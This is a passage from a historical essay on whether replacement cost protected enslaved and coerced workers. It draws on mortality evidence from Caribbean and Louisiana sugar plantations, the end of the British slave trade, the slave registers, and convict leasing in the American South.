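The crop also affected disease. The bacillus that causes tetanus lives in soil, particularly soil rich in manure. Sugar planters had people carry dung to the cane fields in baskets, and these workers lived near the pens where the estate made compost. Midwives often had only rags to dress a newborn's navel. Sheridan describes these surroundings as probably unequalled for producing the tetanus poison. Higman estimated that as many as a quarter of Jamaican births went unrecorded because the babies died within days, chiefly of tetanus.

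Robert Fogel and Engerman, whose estimates of food consumption Barzel used, thought the main difference was in births and traced it to African custom. African mothers usually nursed a child for at least two years, which delays the next pregnancy, and women brought the practice to the Caribbean. Their evidence was that brothers and sisters on plantation lists were further apart in age in the West Indies than in the United States. But these lists include only the children who survived, so a gap of four years could mean long nursing or the death of a child born in between. Stillbirths, hunger and the death of a husband would also lengthen the gap.

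The historian Richard Dunn compared two estates with similar populations, between 300 and 400 people each. At Mesopotamia, a sugar estate in Jamaica, there were 124 births and 233 deaths between 1799 and 1818. At Mount Airy in Virginia, there were 247 births and 128 deaths between 1809 and 1828. Dunn rejected African child-rearing habits and the balance of ages and sexes as explanations. He pointed instead to more exhausting work and poorer food at Mesopotamia, and to the white overseers and bookkeepers there, who he thought were more likely to exploit women sexually.

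A shortage of women reduced the number of births across the Caribbean. Of nearly 50,000 captives landed in Jamaica between 1791 and 1798, 62 per cent were men or boys. Planters preferred men for field work, but African sellers also offered fewer women because their own societies valued women as farmers. Ships to North America carried about the same proportion of men, yet the enslaved population there grew. North American planters did not keep buying captives on the same scale, so over time births evened out the numbers of men and women.

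That leaves sugar. According to Tadman, 60 to 70 per cent of the Africans who survived the Atlantic crossing ended up on sugar plantations. Coffee had the next worst record among plantation crops. Births slightly exceeded deaths on rice plantations and in nineteenth-century Minas Gerais, a Brazilian region that produced mostly for local markets and did not depend on sugar. Some of the Grenadines, a chain of small British Caribbean islands near Grenada, grew cotton. A writer of the time reported that the enslaved population there was increasing greatly, which he attributed to lighter work and plentiful fish. On Grenada itself, where sugar dominated, deaths exceeded births in most years between 1817 and 1831.

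In the Caribbean, however, places that grew sugar usually also had newly arrived Africans, tropical disease and a shortage of women. Higman warned that any explanation based on one cause was "doomed to failure". To separate sugar's effect from the others, historians needed a place where planters grew it without relying on slave ships.

### The Louisiana sugar parishes

Southern Louisiana was such a place. Planters began growing sugar there commercially in the 1790s, and thirteen parishes (counties) eventually produced most of the cane sugar in the United States. After 1808 planters could no longer legally import Africans, so they bought American-born people from Virginia, Maryland, the Carolinas and other slave states, at prices the import ban kept high. These people had not crossed the Atlantic or grown up with African nursing customs, and the federal census counted them every ten years.

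The work was as hard as in the Caribbean. Witnesses told the US Treasury in the 1840s that people worked eighteen hours a day for about seventy days during the boiling season. Planters wanted strong young men for this work, and slave traders as far away as Virginia advertised for people "suited to the New Orleans market". About two-thirds of those they brought to the sugar parishes were male, while the trade to the rest of the South carried men and women in roughly equal numbers. Enslaved people elsewhere dreaded sale to Louisiana, and a British traveller in the 1830s wrote down a song they sang about it.

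Nobody at the time counted how many people traders brought to the sugar parishes, so Tadman estimated the number. He began with the passenger lists that federal law required of ships carrying enslaved people along the coast. To find out how many lists were missing, he compared the surviving ones with a record of sailings from Baltimore that Harriet Beecher Stowe had compiled from the customs house. About two-thirds of the people on her record also appeared in the surviving lists, so he scaled up the totals to account for the missing ones.

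He then used the proportion of men to work out how many of these people went to sugar planters. In the New Orleans lists for the 1840s, 58.43 per cent of the people were male. Among those whom sugar planters bought, the figure was 67.55 per cent, and among everyone else it was 50 per cent. If *s* is the share who went to sugar,

0.6755*s* + 0.5(1 − *s*) = 0.5843

which makes *s* about 0.48. After adding the people whom traders marched overland or sent down the Mississippi, he arrived at about 27,000 for the thirteen parishes in each decade. The rest of the calculation needs only the census.

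| | 1840s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people at the start of the decade | 51,792 | 73,829 |
| People brought in | 26,783 | 26,970 |
| Total if births had equalled deaths | 78,575 | 100,799 |
| Enslaved people at the end of the decade | 73,829 | 87,340 |
| Excess of deaths over births | 4,746 | 13,459 |
| Natural decrease | 6% | 13% |

Across the United States, the enslaved population grew by about 28 per cent in the 1840s and 23 per cent in the 1850s. Tadman thinks the figure for the 1840s is too low because he made a cautious allowance for the overland trade. He thinks natural decrease was probably at least 13 per cent in both decades.

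The estimate of arrivals is the weakest part of the study, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the result. The population of the parishes rose by 13,511 in the 1850s, so for births to have matched deaths, the true number of arrivals would have to be about half of Tadman's figure. Even if traders had brought in nobody, growth of 18 per cent would have been below the national rate. Planters' own estimates at the time ranged from about 1 to 2.8 per cent a year, although the higher ones came from men lobbying for a tariff on foreign sugar, who had reason to exaggerate their costs.

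Malaria was common in southern Louisiana and equally common in the cotton parishes in the west of the state, where births exceeded deaths. In 1860 those parishes had 1,226 children under ten for every thousand women of childbearing age, while the sugar parishes had 922. Some women in the sugar parishes had left children behind when a trader took them away, but that can't account for the whole difference, because the average for all the states that imported enslaved people was 1,104.

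Tadman also divided the loss by cause. If the sugar parishes had matched the enslaved population of the whole country, they would have had 33,890 more people in 1860. Extra deaths among people aged ten or over accounted for 14,920 (44 per cent) of the loss, and a shortage of children accounted for the other 56 per cent. About two-fifths of the shortage of children came from having too few women, and the rest from women bearing fewer children and more of those children dying. So the shortage of women explains only about 22 per cent of the total loss. The adult deaths are especially striking because traders had chosen strong, healthy people for this market.

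Later work by Richard Follett complicates the link between long hours and low births. *‘Lives of living death’* finds that conceptions on large Louisiana sugar estates peaked during the harvest, when working days were longest. Follett attributes the decline during the rest of the year to poor nutrition, overwork, heat and exhaustion. If only working hours had mattered, conceptions should have been lowest at harvest, so food and heat probably mattered too. *Heat, sex, and sugar* argues that sugar work wore women down in different ways throughout the year. In both articles, Follett agrees with Tadman that births were low partly because there were too few women.

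### Why Louisiana cuts both ways

Evidence from Louisiana supports the idea that access to replacements was dangerous. Because about as many girls are born as boys, a planter could keep a mostly male workforce only by continuing to buy people, and the domestic slave trade let him do so. Tadman concludes that deaths exceeded births over the long run only where sugar, slavery and a supply of people for sale were all present. One of his examples of sugar and slavery without a large supply of newcomers is Barbados, where births overtook deaths after the imports stopped.

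But more people died on Louisiana estates than were born there, even though planters paid several times as much for a person as planters in Jamaica had. A prime field hand sold for more than $1,200 in the mid-1850s, while the average captive in Jamaica in the late 1790s had cost £58, or about $265 at the exchange rate of the 1820s. The comparison is loose because it sets a prime worker beside an average one and ignores changes in what money could buy, but the gap is very large. If replacement cost protected people, Louisiana should have been much safer than it was.

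The higher price may have saved some lives. Natural decrease in Louisiana was about 13 per cent a decade, compared with about 20 per cent in the Caribbean. However, people in Louisiana had escaped the Atlantic crossing and the worst of seasoning, which would have lowered the death rate whatever they cost. Both differences applied to the same people, so their effects cannot be separated using the Louisiana figures.

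The high price may have done so little because the crop was so valuable. The value of Louisiana's sugar rose by at least 150 per cent in the 1850s, and a planter had to get the cane to the mill before severe frosts ruined it. He could lose a man worth $1,200 and still profit from the harvest. The missing children, who made up more than half of the shortfall, cost him even less at the time, because he had never paid for them and would have waited years for their work.

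## What changed when the import of captives was stopped?

Parliament outlawed the British slave trade from Africa in 1807. From 1808 a Caribbean planter who lost a worker could legally buy a replacement only from another owner, so the replacement-floor argument predicts that he would take better care of the people he held. British abolitionists similarly expected the ban to make owners encourage births, as the economist Gerald Friedman notes in a comment printed with Higman's *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century* (1986).

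The strength of the import ban as a test depends on why Parliament passed it. If sugar had become unprofitable, planters would have wanted fewer workers anyway, and the ban would have had little effect on the cost of replacing a worker.

### Why Britain gave up the trade

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the British sugar colonies had been in decline since the American War of Independence because of debt, worn-out soil and inefficient labour. In his account, they survived by selling to a protected British market, which they kept oversupplying. Williams admired the abolitionists' campaign but thought the economics were decisive: "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition".

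Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued the opposite, that Britain harmed its own economy by giving up the slave trade when colonial slavery was at the height of its potential. By Drescher's figures, trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long fall began well after the ban. The historian David Brion Davis, who discussed the debate in The New York Review of Books, thinks Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's case.

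The revolution in Saint-Domingue contributed to this growth. In 1791 enslaved people there began a revolt that ended slavery in the colony. They later defeated an army sent by Napoleon, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. This permanently closed the largest market for captives in the Caribbean, but Drescher's *The Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and the British Intercolonial Slave Trade* finds that planters elsewhere in the Caribbean expanded to make up for the lost production. Britain had also captured Trinidad and Demerara (now part of Guyana), which had huge areas of uncultivated land. In 1802 George Canning warned the House of Commons that Trinidad had almost as much unused cane land as Jamaica. Jamaica had taken in nearly 700,000 Africans to reach an enslaved population of 250,000, so settling Trinidad the same way could have brought up to a million more captives across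 the Atlantic.

*Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) revives part of Williams's argument with sugar prices and estimated slave prices from the Jamaica Archives, which point to overproduction and a financial crisis among British planters just before the ban. This is compatible with Drescher's trade figures, because planters who had borrowed to expand while sugar was expensive could be ruined when a glut lowered its price, even if the colonies were exporting more than ever.

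But few planters wanted the ban. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, told his constituents in 1807 that most established West Indian proprietors sincerely believed it would cost them money. The pressure came from the British public. Drescher estimates that two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the town's first petition against the trade in December 1787. In the 1780s and 1790s, petitions against the slave trade outnumbered those on any other single issue. Parliament debated abolition almost every year from 1788, often with close votes, and candidates fought elections over it. Davis complains that Drescher never explains how public opinion led to legislation. This is a real gap, because Parliament ignored mass petitions on other subjects.

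The planters' financial troubles may have weakened their resistance at a crucial moment, but they don't explain why Britain then spent some £12 million between 1816 and 1865 trying to suppress other countries' slave trades. Planters also still wanted captives. The historian David Eltis, whose work Davis also reviewed, estimates that an open British trade would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830. Since a political decision cut off the supply, the ban is a fairly good test of the argument.

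### What the slave registers recorded

Much of the evidence about what followed comes from registers that Britain introduced to catch smugglers. Trinidad's owners made the first returns in 1813, and Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, dates the general requirement to 1816. Each owner had to list the name, sex, age, colour and birthplace of every person he held. Some colonies also asked for occupations, heights and family relations. Later returns, usually every three years, recorded births, deaths, transfers, escapes and grants of freedom. In April 1818 the House of Commons asked for any accounts of how enslaved populations had changed since 1807, and had the replies printed as *Papers relating to the treatment of slaves in the colonies*.

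Higman warns that owners under-recorded both births and deaths. A baby who was born and died between two returns might never appear in the registers. Jamaica, which held almost half of the enslaved people in the British Caribbean, did not record occupations. The registers also began several years after the ban, so historians can't use them to compare an estate before and after it.

According to Higman, the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 in 1807 to 665,000 in 1834, a loss of 14 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent a year. Jamaica lost 10.8 per cent, or about 0.4 per cent a year, whereas Sheridan put its natural decrease in the late eighteenth century at 2.0 per cent a year. The 0.4 per cent figure also includes people who gained their freedom. The new sugar colonies, which Britain had acquired from 1763 onwards, lost 25.3 per cent. Barbados was the only major sugar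 colony where births exceeded deaths.

These differences do not follow the cost of replacing people. When Parliament abolished slavery, it compensated the owners and paid nothing to the people they had held. It based the rates on what people had sold for in each colony between 1823 and 1830. The payments were lower than the sale prices, but they show where people were most expensive to replace.

| Colony | Average compensation to owners per working person | Born in Africa, about 1817 | Enslaved population |
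|---|---|---|---|
| Trinidad | £55.5 | Over 50% | 25,600 in 1813; 20,700 in 1834 |
| Barbados | £24.9 | 7% | 78,000 in 1817; 83,000 in 1834 |
| Jamaica | £22.9 | Over 35% | 347,000 in 1810; 311,000 in 1834 |

Owners in Trinidad stood to lose by far the most money when an enslaved person died, yet the island's enslaved population fell by about a fifth. Prices in Barbados and Jamaica were similar, but the enslaved population grew in Barbados and shrank in Jamaica. Population change tracked the share of enslaved people born in Africa much more closely than it tracked price.

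Prices for enslaved people were high in Trinidad because its land was productive. Gerald Friedman, in *The Heights of Slaves in Trinidad* (1982), reports that output per enslaved person there was three times that of Barbados and 70 per cent above Jamaica's. Sugar made workers expensive, but it also made driving them hard profitable, as it did on the Louisiana estates.

The British government largely prevented owners in the poorer colonies from selling people to the richer ones, which would normally have brought prices closer together. From 1805 it capped the number of people owners could move to the newest colonies each year at 3 per cent of the enslaved population there, or at that year's decrease in the population if that was smaller. When it removed the cap in 1818, it added a rule against breaking up families, including children under fourteen. Fewer than a thousand people a year reached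 Trinidad and Demerara between 1808 and 1833, according to Drescher. By the 1830s, compensation for a field worker in British Guiana, which included Demerara, was nearly three times the figure in St Kitts.

### What the ban changed without better treatment

Some of the fall in natural decrease would have happened even if owners had treated enslaved people no better than before. By Drescher's figures, ships brought 24,900 captives a year to the British West Indies in about 1804–05. If a quarter of them died within three years, as happened at Worthy Park in Jamaica, about 6,200 people were dying each year in seasoning, or eight for every thousand enslaved people in the colonies. This estimate is rough, since some of them would have died anyway and traders took some captives on to foreign colonies, but it is larger than the whole yearly loss of population after the ban.

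Slave ships had brought more men than women, but after 1815 most colonies had more enslaved women than men. In rural Trinidad in 1813, women and girls made up 43.5 per cent of the enslaved population. If that share rose to half, births per thousand people would rise by about 15 per cent, even if each woman had no more children than before. In Barbados, the share was already above half in 1817, with 84 males for every 100 females.

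Ageing had the opposite effect. Most captives had arrived as young adults, and after 1808 no younger captives came to replace them. In Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo, the average age of enslaved people rose from 25 in 1817 to 30 in 1832, and the share over fifty rose from 4.3 to 14.1 per cent. Older people die at higher rates, and women past a certain age have no more children. So in a colony that had recently imported many Africans, deaths were likely to exceed births by a growing margin for decades, even if slave owners became kinder.

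Totals for the whole population can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 400 people in a population of 1,000 come from Africa. In one year they have 6 births and 12 deaths, while the 600 island-born people have 18 births and 19 deaths, so deaths exceed births by 7. All the babies count as island-born. Fifteen years later, the population consists of about 200 elderly Africans, who have no births and 15 deaths that year, and 660 island-born people, who have 23 births and 20 deaths. Total deaths now exceed total births by 12, although island-born people have more births than deaths.

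Ward found this pattern in Jamaica, where deaths exceeded births by a widening margin between 1817 and 1832. When Ward separated Africans from island-born people, the deficit came mainly from the ageing of the last Africans to arrive. By the late 1820s, island-born people were having enough children to maintain their numbers. Some historians have concluded instead that treatment got worse because sugar prices were low and owners expected emancipation. Owners who expected to lose their workers soon would have had less reason to preserve their health, but these historians had used figures that combined Africans and island-born people.

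The difference between island-born and African-born people also helps explain why Trinidad did so much worse than Barbados. Friedman found that death rates in Trinidad in 1813–15 were nearly 40 per cent lower among island-born men than among African-born men. Trinidad had far more African-born people, so some of the gap between the two islands would have existed even under identical treatment.

### Evidence of better care

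Owners began trying to raise more enslaved children before the ban. Turner (2011), in *Home-grown Slaves*, dates the change in Jamaica from 1788, when abolitionists began to scrutinise the trade and planters had to consider how they would manage without it. Planters there changed women's working lives to increase births. In the same period, Philip Gibbes gave mothers in Barbados payments and time off. In 1797 Grenada passed *An Act for the better protection and for promoting the natural increase* of its enslaved population. A comparison that started in 1807 would therefore miss anything owners did while the ban was only a threat.

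The strongest evidence of improvement from the registers is Ward's finding that the survival of infants and young children in Jamaica rose considerably. These children would not do much productive work for years, so he concludes that owners were planning for the long term and did not expect emancipation soon. The full article calls the owners' efforts to encourage births and keep children alive "pro-natalist measures". Parents may also be responsible for much of the improvement. The registers missed some infants who died, so the trend is reliable only if owners' record-keeping stayed about the same.

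*The amelioration of British West Indian slavery* (Ward 2018) provides separate evidence from the heights recorded in descriptions of runaways held in Jamaican workhouses between 1788 and 1838. The average height of adults born in Jamaica rose, and their height advantage over people born in Africa widened. Because adult height depends heavily on food and illness in childhood, this suggests that children were better fed. It also fits the feeding model of Rees, Komlos and colleagues, since planters who could no longer buy adults had more reason to feed children well.

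The workhouse records give limited information about ages, and a disproportionate number of the detainees came from towns. Ward used estate records and measurements from the eastern Caribbean to address these weaknesses, and concluded that amelioration was real and deliberate. The heights and the registers have different flaws but point the same way, so some improvement in childhood conditions is fairly likely.

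Women gained less relief than the talk of encouraging births suggested. David Collins, the St Vincent doctor, proposed in 1811 that owners reduce a woman's field work six to eight weeks before she gave birth. She could resume some of it about four weeks afterwards. Friedman infers that at least some owners demanded more work than this, and suggests that heavy labour in pregnancy led to weak, underweight babies. Morgan reports that about half of the enslaved women in the British Caribbean were childless in the mid-eighteenth century, and as many as a third still were at emancipation, compared with a tenth in the United States.

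Defenders of slavery publicised the places where births did exceed deaths. For example, they used Grand Sable, a sugar estate on St Vincent, to argue that humane owners could improve slavery without interference from London. Smith (2018), in *'Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment'*, examined the estate's population history and found that the explanations opponents of abolition had given for it were inadequate.

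### Why fewer workers could mean harder work

Scarcity gave owners a reason both to care better for children and to drive adults harder. An owner who couldn't replace lost workers still had the same fields, mill and debts, so another hour's work from the people who remained could be worth more to him. In the earlier model, scarcity can raise both the extra revenue from harder work and the replacement cost *P*, and the owner eases off only if *P* rises by a larger proportion.

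A planter who lost a worker might also lose less sugar than the worker's price suggests. Smith's analysis of 108 St Vincent sugar estates between 1817 and 1827 implies that an estate with 10 per cent fewer people made only about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent less sugar. The figures don't show how estates managed this, but the remaining people may have worked harder.

The most detailed evidence comes from Mesopotamia, the Jamaican estate that Richard Dunn compared with Mount Airy. Its owner, Joseph Foster Barham II, was a member of Parliament who voted to abolish the slave trade because its cruelty appalled him. He stopped buying newly arrived Africans in 1792, fifteen years before the law required it. The estate then sent more women to the cane fields. According to Brasenose College's *Research Sketch*, women who came to the estate after 1792 had about a 55 to 75 per cent higher risk of death than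 those who came earlier.

In *Surviving slavery*, Forster and Smith (2011) used records of 1,099 people who lived at Mesopotamia between 1762 and 1832. They found no similar increase in risk for men. They also measured the effect of field work. Managers moved people to lighter jobs when their health failed, so simply comparing field workers with others would understate the harm of field work. Forster and Smith therefore compared how long people lived with an estimate of how long they would have lived had they never worked in the fields. Continuous field work shortened survival by about 30 per cent.

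This evidence comes from one estate, and the researchers offer the change in women's work only as a possible explanation for the higher death rate. But Foster Barham was among the most sympathetic owners in the islands, and he chose to stop buying captives from the slave ships. If that decision harmed the health of women on his estate, the end of imports probably harmed women elsewhere too.

Higman's occupational records show why the burden fell on women. Planters trained men as carpenters, coopers and sugar boilers and made many of them drivers, but confined almost all women to the fields or the house. When ships stopped bringing young men, women had to fill more of the field gangs. In rural St Lucia in 1815, women and girls were 54 per cent of the enslaved population and 59 per cent of its field labourers. They dug cane holes and worked nights in the mills, as men did. In Trinidad and Berbice,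 where more men had recently arrived from Africa, men still made up most of the field labourers.

Owners also moved people into sugar, the crop with the highest death rate. Its share of enslaved people in the new sugar colonies rose from 54.7 per cent in 1810 to 70.5 per cent in 1830. The enslaved population of those colonies fell by about 47,000 over the same period, but the number of people attached to sugar rose from about 135,000 to 140,000. Friedman observes that owners in the American South did something similar when labour was scarce, keeping people in the gangs that grew the main crops and taking them out of other work. A high replacement cost therefore did not stop owners from moving people to more dangerous work if it paid enough.

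Barbados, where the population grew, kept most of its people alive partly by putting very young children to work. More than 40 per cent of enslaved people there were in the fields by the age of nine and more than 70 per cent by fourteen, compared with only 5 and 25 per cent in Trinidad. Higman thinks this helped Barbadian planters maintain output while demanding relatively little working time from their strongest adults. Friedman points out that putting children to work made them cheaper for an owner to raise. The work may also have exposed them to disease, because children's gangs often gathered animal and human waste for fertiliser.

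It is much less certain how much working hours changed across the region. Ward notes that there is little direct evidence about workloads, food or punishment in these years, so historians rely heavily on births and deaths. There is a strong case that women at Mesopotamia were driven harder, and it is plausible that workers were too in the colonies that moved people into sugar, but there is no good evidence that this happened everywhere.

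### The United States and Brazil

The United States closed its ports to the slave trade in 1808, but births among enslaved people there had exceeded deaths for about a century, so their numbers did not depend on imports. The enslaved population rose from 1.54 million in 1820 to 2.01 million in 1830. Planters in the expanding cotton and sugar states could still buy workers from older states such as Virginia. By Drescher's figures, about 16,200 people a year entered the importing states between 1808 and 1833, some twenty times as many as reached Trinidad and Demerara. No rule like the British one protected these people's families from separation.

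Brazil is closer to the Caribbean case. It had relied on Africa for most of its workers, and took in about 34,800 captives a year between 1808 and 1833. The trade to Brazil largely ended after a law of 1850, while Cuba's continued into the 1860s. Estimates that Drescher reproduces put Brazil's enslaved population at between 1.9 and 2.3 million in about 1850 and at 1.7 million in 1864. This fall of 9 to 24 per cent includes people who gained their freedom as well as those who died. Many of the people still enslaved were Africans who had arrived as young adults before the ban, so more deaths than births could be expected even if treatment had improved. Separating this effect from any change in treatment would require separate counts of births and deaths for Africans and locally born people, which Ward had for Jamaica.

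## What happened when employers hired people they did not own?

An employer who hired workers for a term lost less when one died than an owner did, so the replacement floor implies that hired people should have fared worse than owned ones. Convict leasing in the American South and the contracts that took Chinese men to Cuba both test this prediction. Convict leasing is better documented, because several states published how many prisoners they held and how many died.

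### What a lessee stood to lose

The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery except as a punishment for crime. The Civil War had wrecked most Southern prisons, and the states had little money to rebuild them. They leased prisoners to private companies and handed over responsibility for custody along with the labour (Adamson 1983, *Punishment after Slavery*). In Georgia, lessees paid the state for a fixed number of prisoners and bore the whole cost of keeping them (Muller 2018, *Freedom and Convict Leasing in the Postbellum South*), so they kept any money they saved on food.

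At first many lessees paid nothing for the prisoners. Railroad companies in Alabama got them free until 1875, and Arkansas and Mississippi for a time paid contractors to take them. In 1874 Joseph E. Brown, Georgia's wartime governor, leased 100 men for his coal mines at $11 each, less than a hundredth of the price of a prime field hand twenty years earlier.

Mancini's *One Dies, Get Another* (1996), a history of convict leasing, takes its title from a remark usually attributed to an unnamed Southern delegate at an 1883 conference on charities and prisons in Louisville. The delegate supposedly said that a slave owner could afford a doctor for a good worker, but nobody owned the convicts. An anonymous remark is poor evidence of how lessees behaved, though it is a very clear statement of the replacement-floor argument and its limit.

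It also leaves out what a lessee lost when a convict died. In 1883 Tennessee advertised a six-year lease of all its convicts for at least $100,000 a year. The state had held 1,336 people the previous December, so the minimum was about $75 a year for each. If a convict died, the lessee still owed the full sum, and the courts would not convict an extra man to replace him. The lessee therefore lost what the dead man would have earned him until the sentence or the lease ran out, which could be several years' profit.

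Alabama charged a monthly fee for each prisoner, and in 1888 the Tennessee Coal, Iron, and Railroad Company (TCI) agreed to pay between $9 and $18.50, depending on the prisoner's ability. If the fee stopped when a man died, the company lost little except his skill and the time until a replacement arrived. In the earlier model, a monthly fee acts like upkeep, *c*, because the employer pays it only while the worker is there. It does not add to *P*, the cost of replacing someone who dies. A higher fee would make a company want fewer prisoners but would give it no more reason to keep them alive.

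New laws also kept the camps full. Mississippi made stealing a pig, or anything else worth more than $10, punishable by up to five years' hard labour, and its convict population rose from 272 in 1874 to 1,072 at the end of 1877. Georgia's convict population more than tripled in the two years after it passed a similar law. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Convict Lease System*, an 1875 Arkansas law set a sentence of one to five years for stealing property worth $2, and the leaseholder profited greatly from the new convicts.

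Some lessees sublet prisoners to others, which further separated the state from the people it had sentenced. In 1874 the president of Louisiana's penitentiary board said that the convicts might be "at the bottom of the Mississippi for all I know". But a state could make losing a prisoner expensive when it wanted to. South Carolina charged lessees for each prisoner who escaped, and by 1881 they owed the state about $25,000.

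Prisoners worked wherever employers wanted large gangs of cheap labour. More than 5,000 were building Southern railroads in 1884. Others dug coal, made bricks, cut timber or collected turpentine. Mississippi and Louisiana sent most of their prisoners to plantations, and Texas sent many to grow sugar. The newspaper Weekly Mississippi Pilot objected that on plantations convicts would become slaves of the state under masters who wanted only "to get as much service out of them as they can".

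### How many prisoners died

The Louisiana novelist George Washington Cable collected the states' own prison reports and read a paper on them at the Louisville conference, reprinted in his *The Silent South* (1885). The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Convict-Lease System* has later counts from that state's coal mines. The last column of the table shows deaths per prisoner per year.

| Prisoners | Period | Number held | Deaths | Deaths per 100 a year |
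|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, railroad gangs | 1879–80 | 776 | 178 | 11.5 |
| Texas, all state convicts | Two years to October 1880 | About 2,000 | 256 | 6.4 |
| Virginia, one railroad | Year to September 1881 | 260 | About 29 | 11 |
| Virginia, inside the prison | Year to September 1881 | About 600 | About 9 | 1.5 |
| Alabama, state prisoners in mines | Two years to 1896 | 1,710 | 233 | 6.8 |
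| Alabama, county prisoners in mines | Two years to 1896 | 745 | 181 | 12.1 |

Virginia offers the clearest comparison, because the state held prisoners both on the railroad and inside the prison walls in the same year. Those on the railroad died at about seven times the rate of those inside. Accidents explain only part of the difference, since the railroad's death rate was still around 8 per cent without them.

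These rates probably understate the harm. North Carolina leased out only able-bodied prisoners, so the gangs should have been healthier than the people left behind. Its death count includes 21 men whom the railroads sent back to die in prison, but elsewhere such deaths could easily go uncounted. In Alabama, mine officials often sent sick or dying prisoners home. The Alabama rates are approximate because they are based on the number of prisoners at the end of the period. The encyclopedia gives a yearly rate of 4 to 5 per cent for state prisoners, which is lower than its own counts imply.

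Some of the worst reports are not based on a full count. Cable found a death rate of 14 per cent in Louisiana in 1881 and more than 8 per cent a year in Mississippi's outside gangs. Louisiana published no report, so Cable relied on figures from its governor. In Mississippi, a grand jury examined what had happened to 204 prisoners leased in January 1887. By June, according to the Equal Justice Initiative (2020), 20 had died and 23 more had gone back to the penitentiary. Many of the prisoners the jury saw were emaciated, and many had scars and blisters from beatings.

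Garland Brinkley (1999), in a review of Mancini's book, gives a much higher figure, stating that leased convicts in Alabama died at about ten times the rate of prisoners in states without leasing. Ten times is too high for most of the places with usable counts. Cable's figures imply that about 16 prisoners per thousand died each year in a properly managed American prison, so ten times that rate would be about 160 per thousand. In the mid-1890s, Alabama's state prisoners died at roughly four times the normal rate and its county prisoners at between seven and eight times. Some Texas wood-cutting camps were far above ten times, since more than half of their average population died within two years.

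Brinkley also writes that a quarter of all Black leased convicts died in 1873. He lists this among figures for Alabama but does not name the state. Alabama's railroad prisoners did die at extremely high rates before 1875, so a quarter is possible, but confirming it would require a count of prisoners and deaths. His claim that leasing supplied 73 per cent of Alabama's revenue in 1898 is also doubtful. The Alabama Department of Archives & History's *Alabama Convict Labor Revenue and Demographics, 1896* (2021) puts the share from state convicts at no more than 25 per cent, even in the peak year of 1918.

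Cable exaggerated too when he claimed that nobody could expect to survive ten years. In December 1881, Mississippi held 117 people with fixed sentences of ten years or more, and only two had served ten. But the state had only 272 convicts in 1874, so few of those held in 1881 could have been inside that long, and pardons and escapes had removed others.

### Work, race and the lack of a defender

Around 1830, 20 to 30 of every thousand enslaved people in the United States died each year, many of them infants. In the gangs and mines in the table, 60 to 120 of every thousand leased prisoners died each year, although most were men and older boys, who would normally die at much lower rates than a whole population. This difference in age makes the gap between the two groups larger than it first appears.

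Some prisoners arrived already ill. The Texas superintendent reported that men who had caught incurable diseases in county jails went straight to the hardest labour and soon broke down. The work was also dangerous. An explosion at Alabama's Banner mine killed 123 Black county prisoners in 1911. But danger underground cannot be the whole explanation, because in Texas prisoners died at a slightly higher rate on plantations (49 per thousand a year) than on railroad construction (47). In 1881–82 the Texas prison hospital also treated 51 cases of scurvy, which is caused by a poor diet.

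Slave owners had also held racial contempt, but it may have become more dangerous after emancipation, when white Southerners were using violence to drive Black men out of politics. Adamson argues that brutality in the camps went far beyond what was needed to keep prisoners working. Race also affected who faced the worst conditions. About half of the prisoners in Texas were Black, and the state sent Black prisoners to the sugar plantations while giving white and Latino prisoners safer work.

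Lessees had their own reasons for choosing the whip. Tennessee's warden explained that a lessee wanted punishments that would not deprive him of "the labor of the man", and a whipped prisoner could go back to work sooner than one locked in a cell. Brown, by then a senator and still a lessee, defended whipping in a speech that Who Built America? reprints as *Senator Joseph Brown Defends Convict Leasing*. He said there was no alternative to the strap because convicts were already in prison.

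The journalist Ida B. Wells wrote in *The Convict Lease System* (1893) that most Black defendants had neither money for lawyers nor influential friends. Muller's work on Georgia shows that white landowners in the cotton counties often stepped in to keep accused workers out of prison, because they would lose the labour of anyone sent to the mines. Black men were more likely to go to prison for property crimes in densely populated counties. They were also more than 50 per cent more likely to do so in counties where Black people had acquired more land than in counties where they had acquired very little.

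Demand for a man's labour could protect him from the convict camps. But some landowners abused this protection by having workers arrested on false charges, paying their fines and forcing them to work off the debt. Nobody knows how many people they trapped this way.

Alabama's state and county prisoners suggest how much officials inside the system could do to protect the people in it. Both groups were leased and worked in coal mines, and at least nine in ten people in each were Black. State prisoners had a board of inspectors. From 1885 its chief, Reginald Dawson, and two colleagues visited regularly, reduced workloads and punishments, and gave prisoners cards showing when their sentences ended. County prisoners had much less protection and died at almost twice the rate. The two groups worked in different mines, so inspection may not explain all of the difference, but it is hard to attribute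 the difference to ownership or race.

Skill could help a prisoner too. Mary Ellen Curtin, a historian of Alabama's Black prisoners, argues that they used their skill as miners to demand better treatment. But skill could also prolong their imprisonment, because coal officials often faked reports of bad conduct to keep experienced men past their release dates. An owner would have had no need to do this. A skilled prisoner might have been better off if he had been easier to replace.

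### Why leasing ended

Mancini argues that rising lease prices and years of economic decline ended convict leasing, and that moral opposition was a minor force. Wells reported that contractors paid 30 or 40 cents a day for convicts when free labour cost a dollar. Brinkley explains that as states granted leases less as political favours and more on the market, the cost rose until it was close to the free wage. He also points out that newspapers in every state exposed the abuses within two years of the first leases and generally did so again in each election cycle, so exposure alone was not enough to end leasing.

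Tennessee's free miners both exposed convict leasing and fought it. Where coal companies brought in convicts, pay fell from $1.25 to 50 cents a ton, and TCI admitted that it used prisoners mainly to break strikes and undermine unions. In 1891 and 1892, armed miners seized stockades and freed prisoners or sent them away by train. The state called out its militia, and leasing ended there in 1896. This partly fits Mancini's account, because the revolt made convict labour more expensive. But the extra cost came from organised workers protecting their wages, and the market would not have produced it without them.

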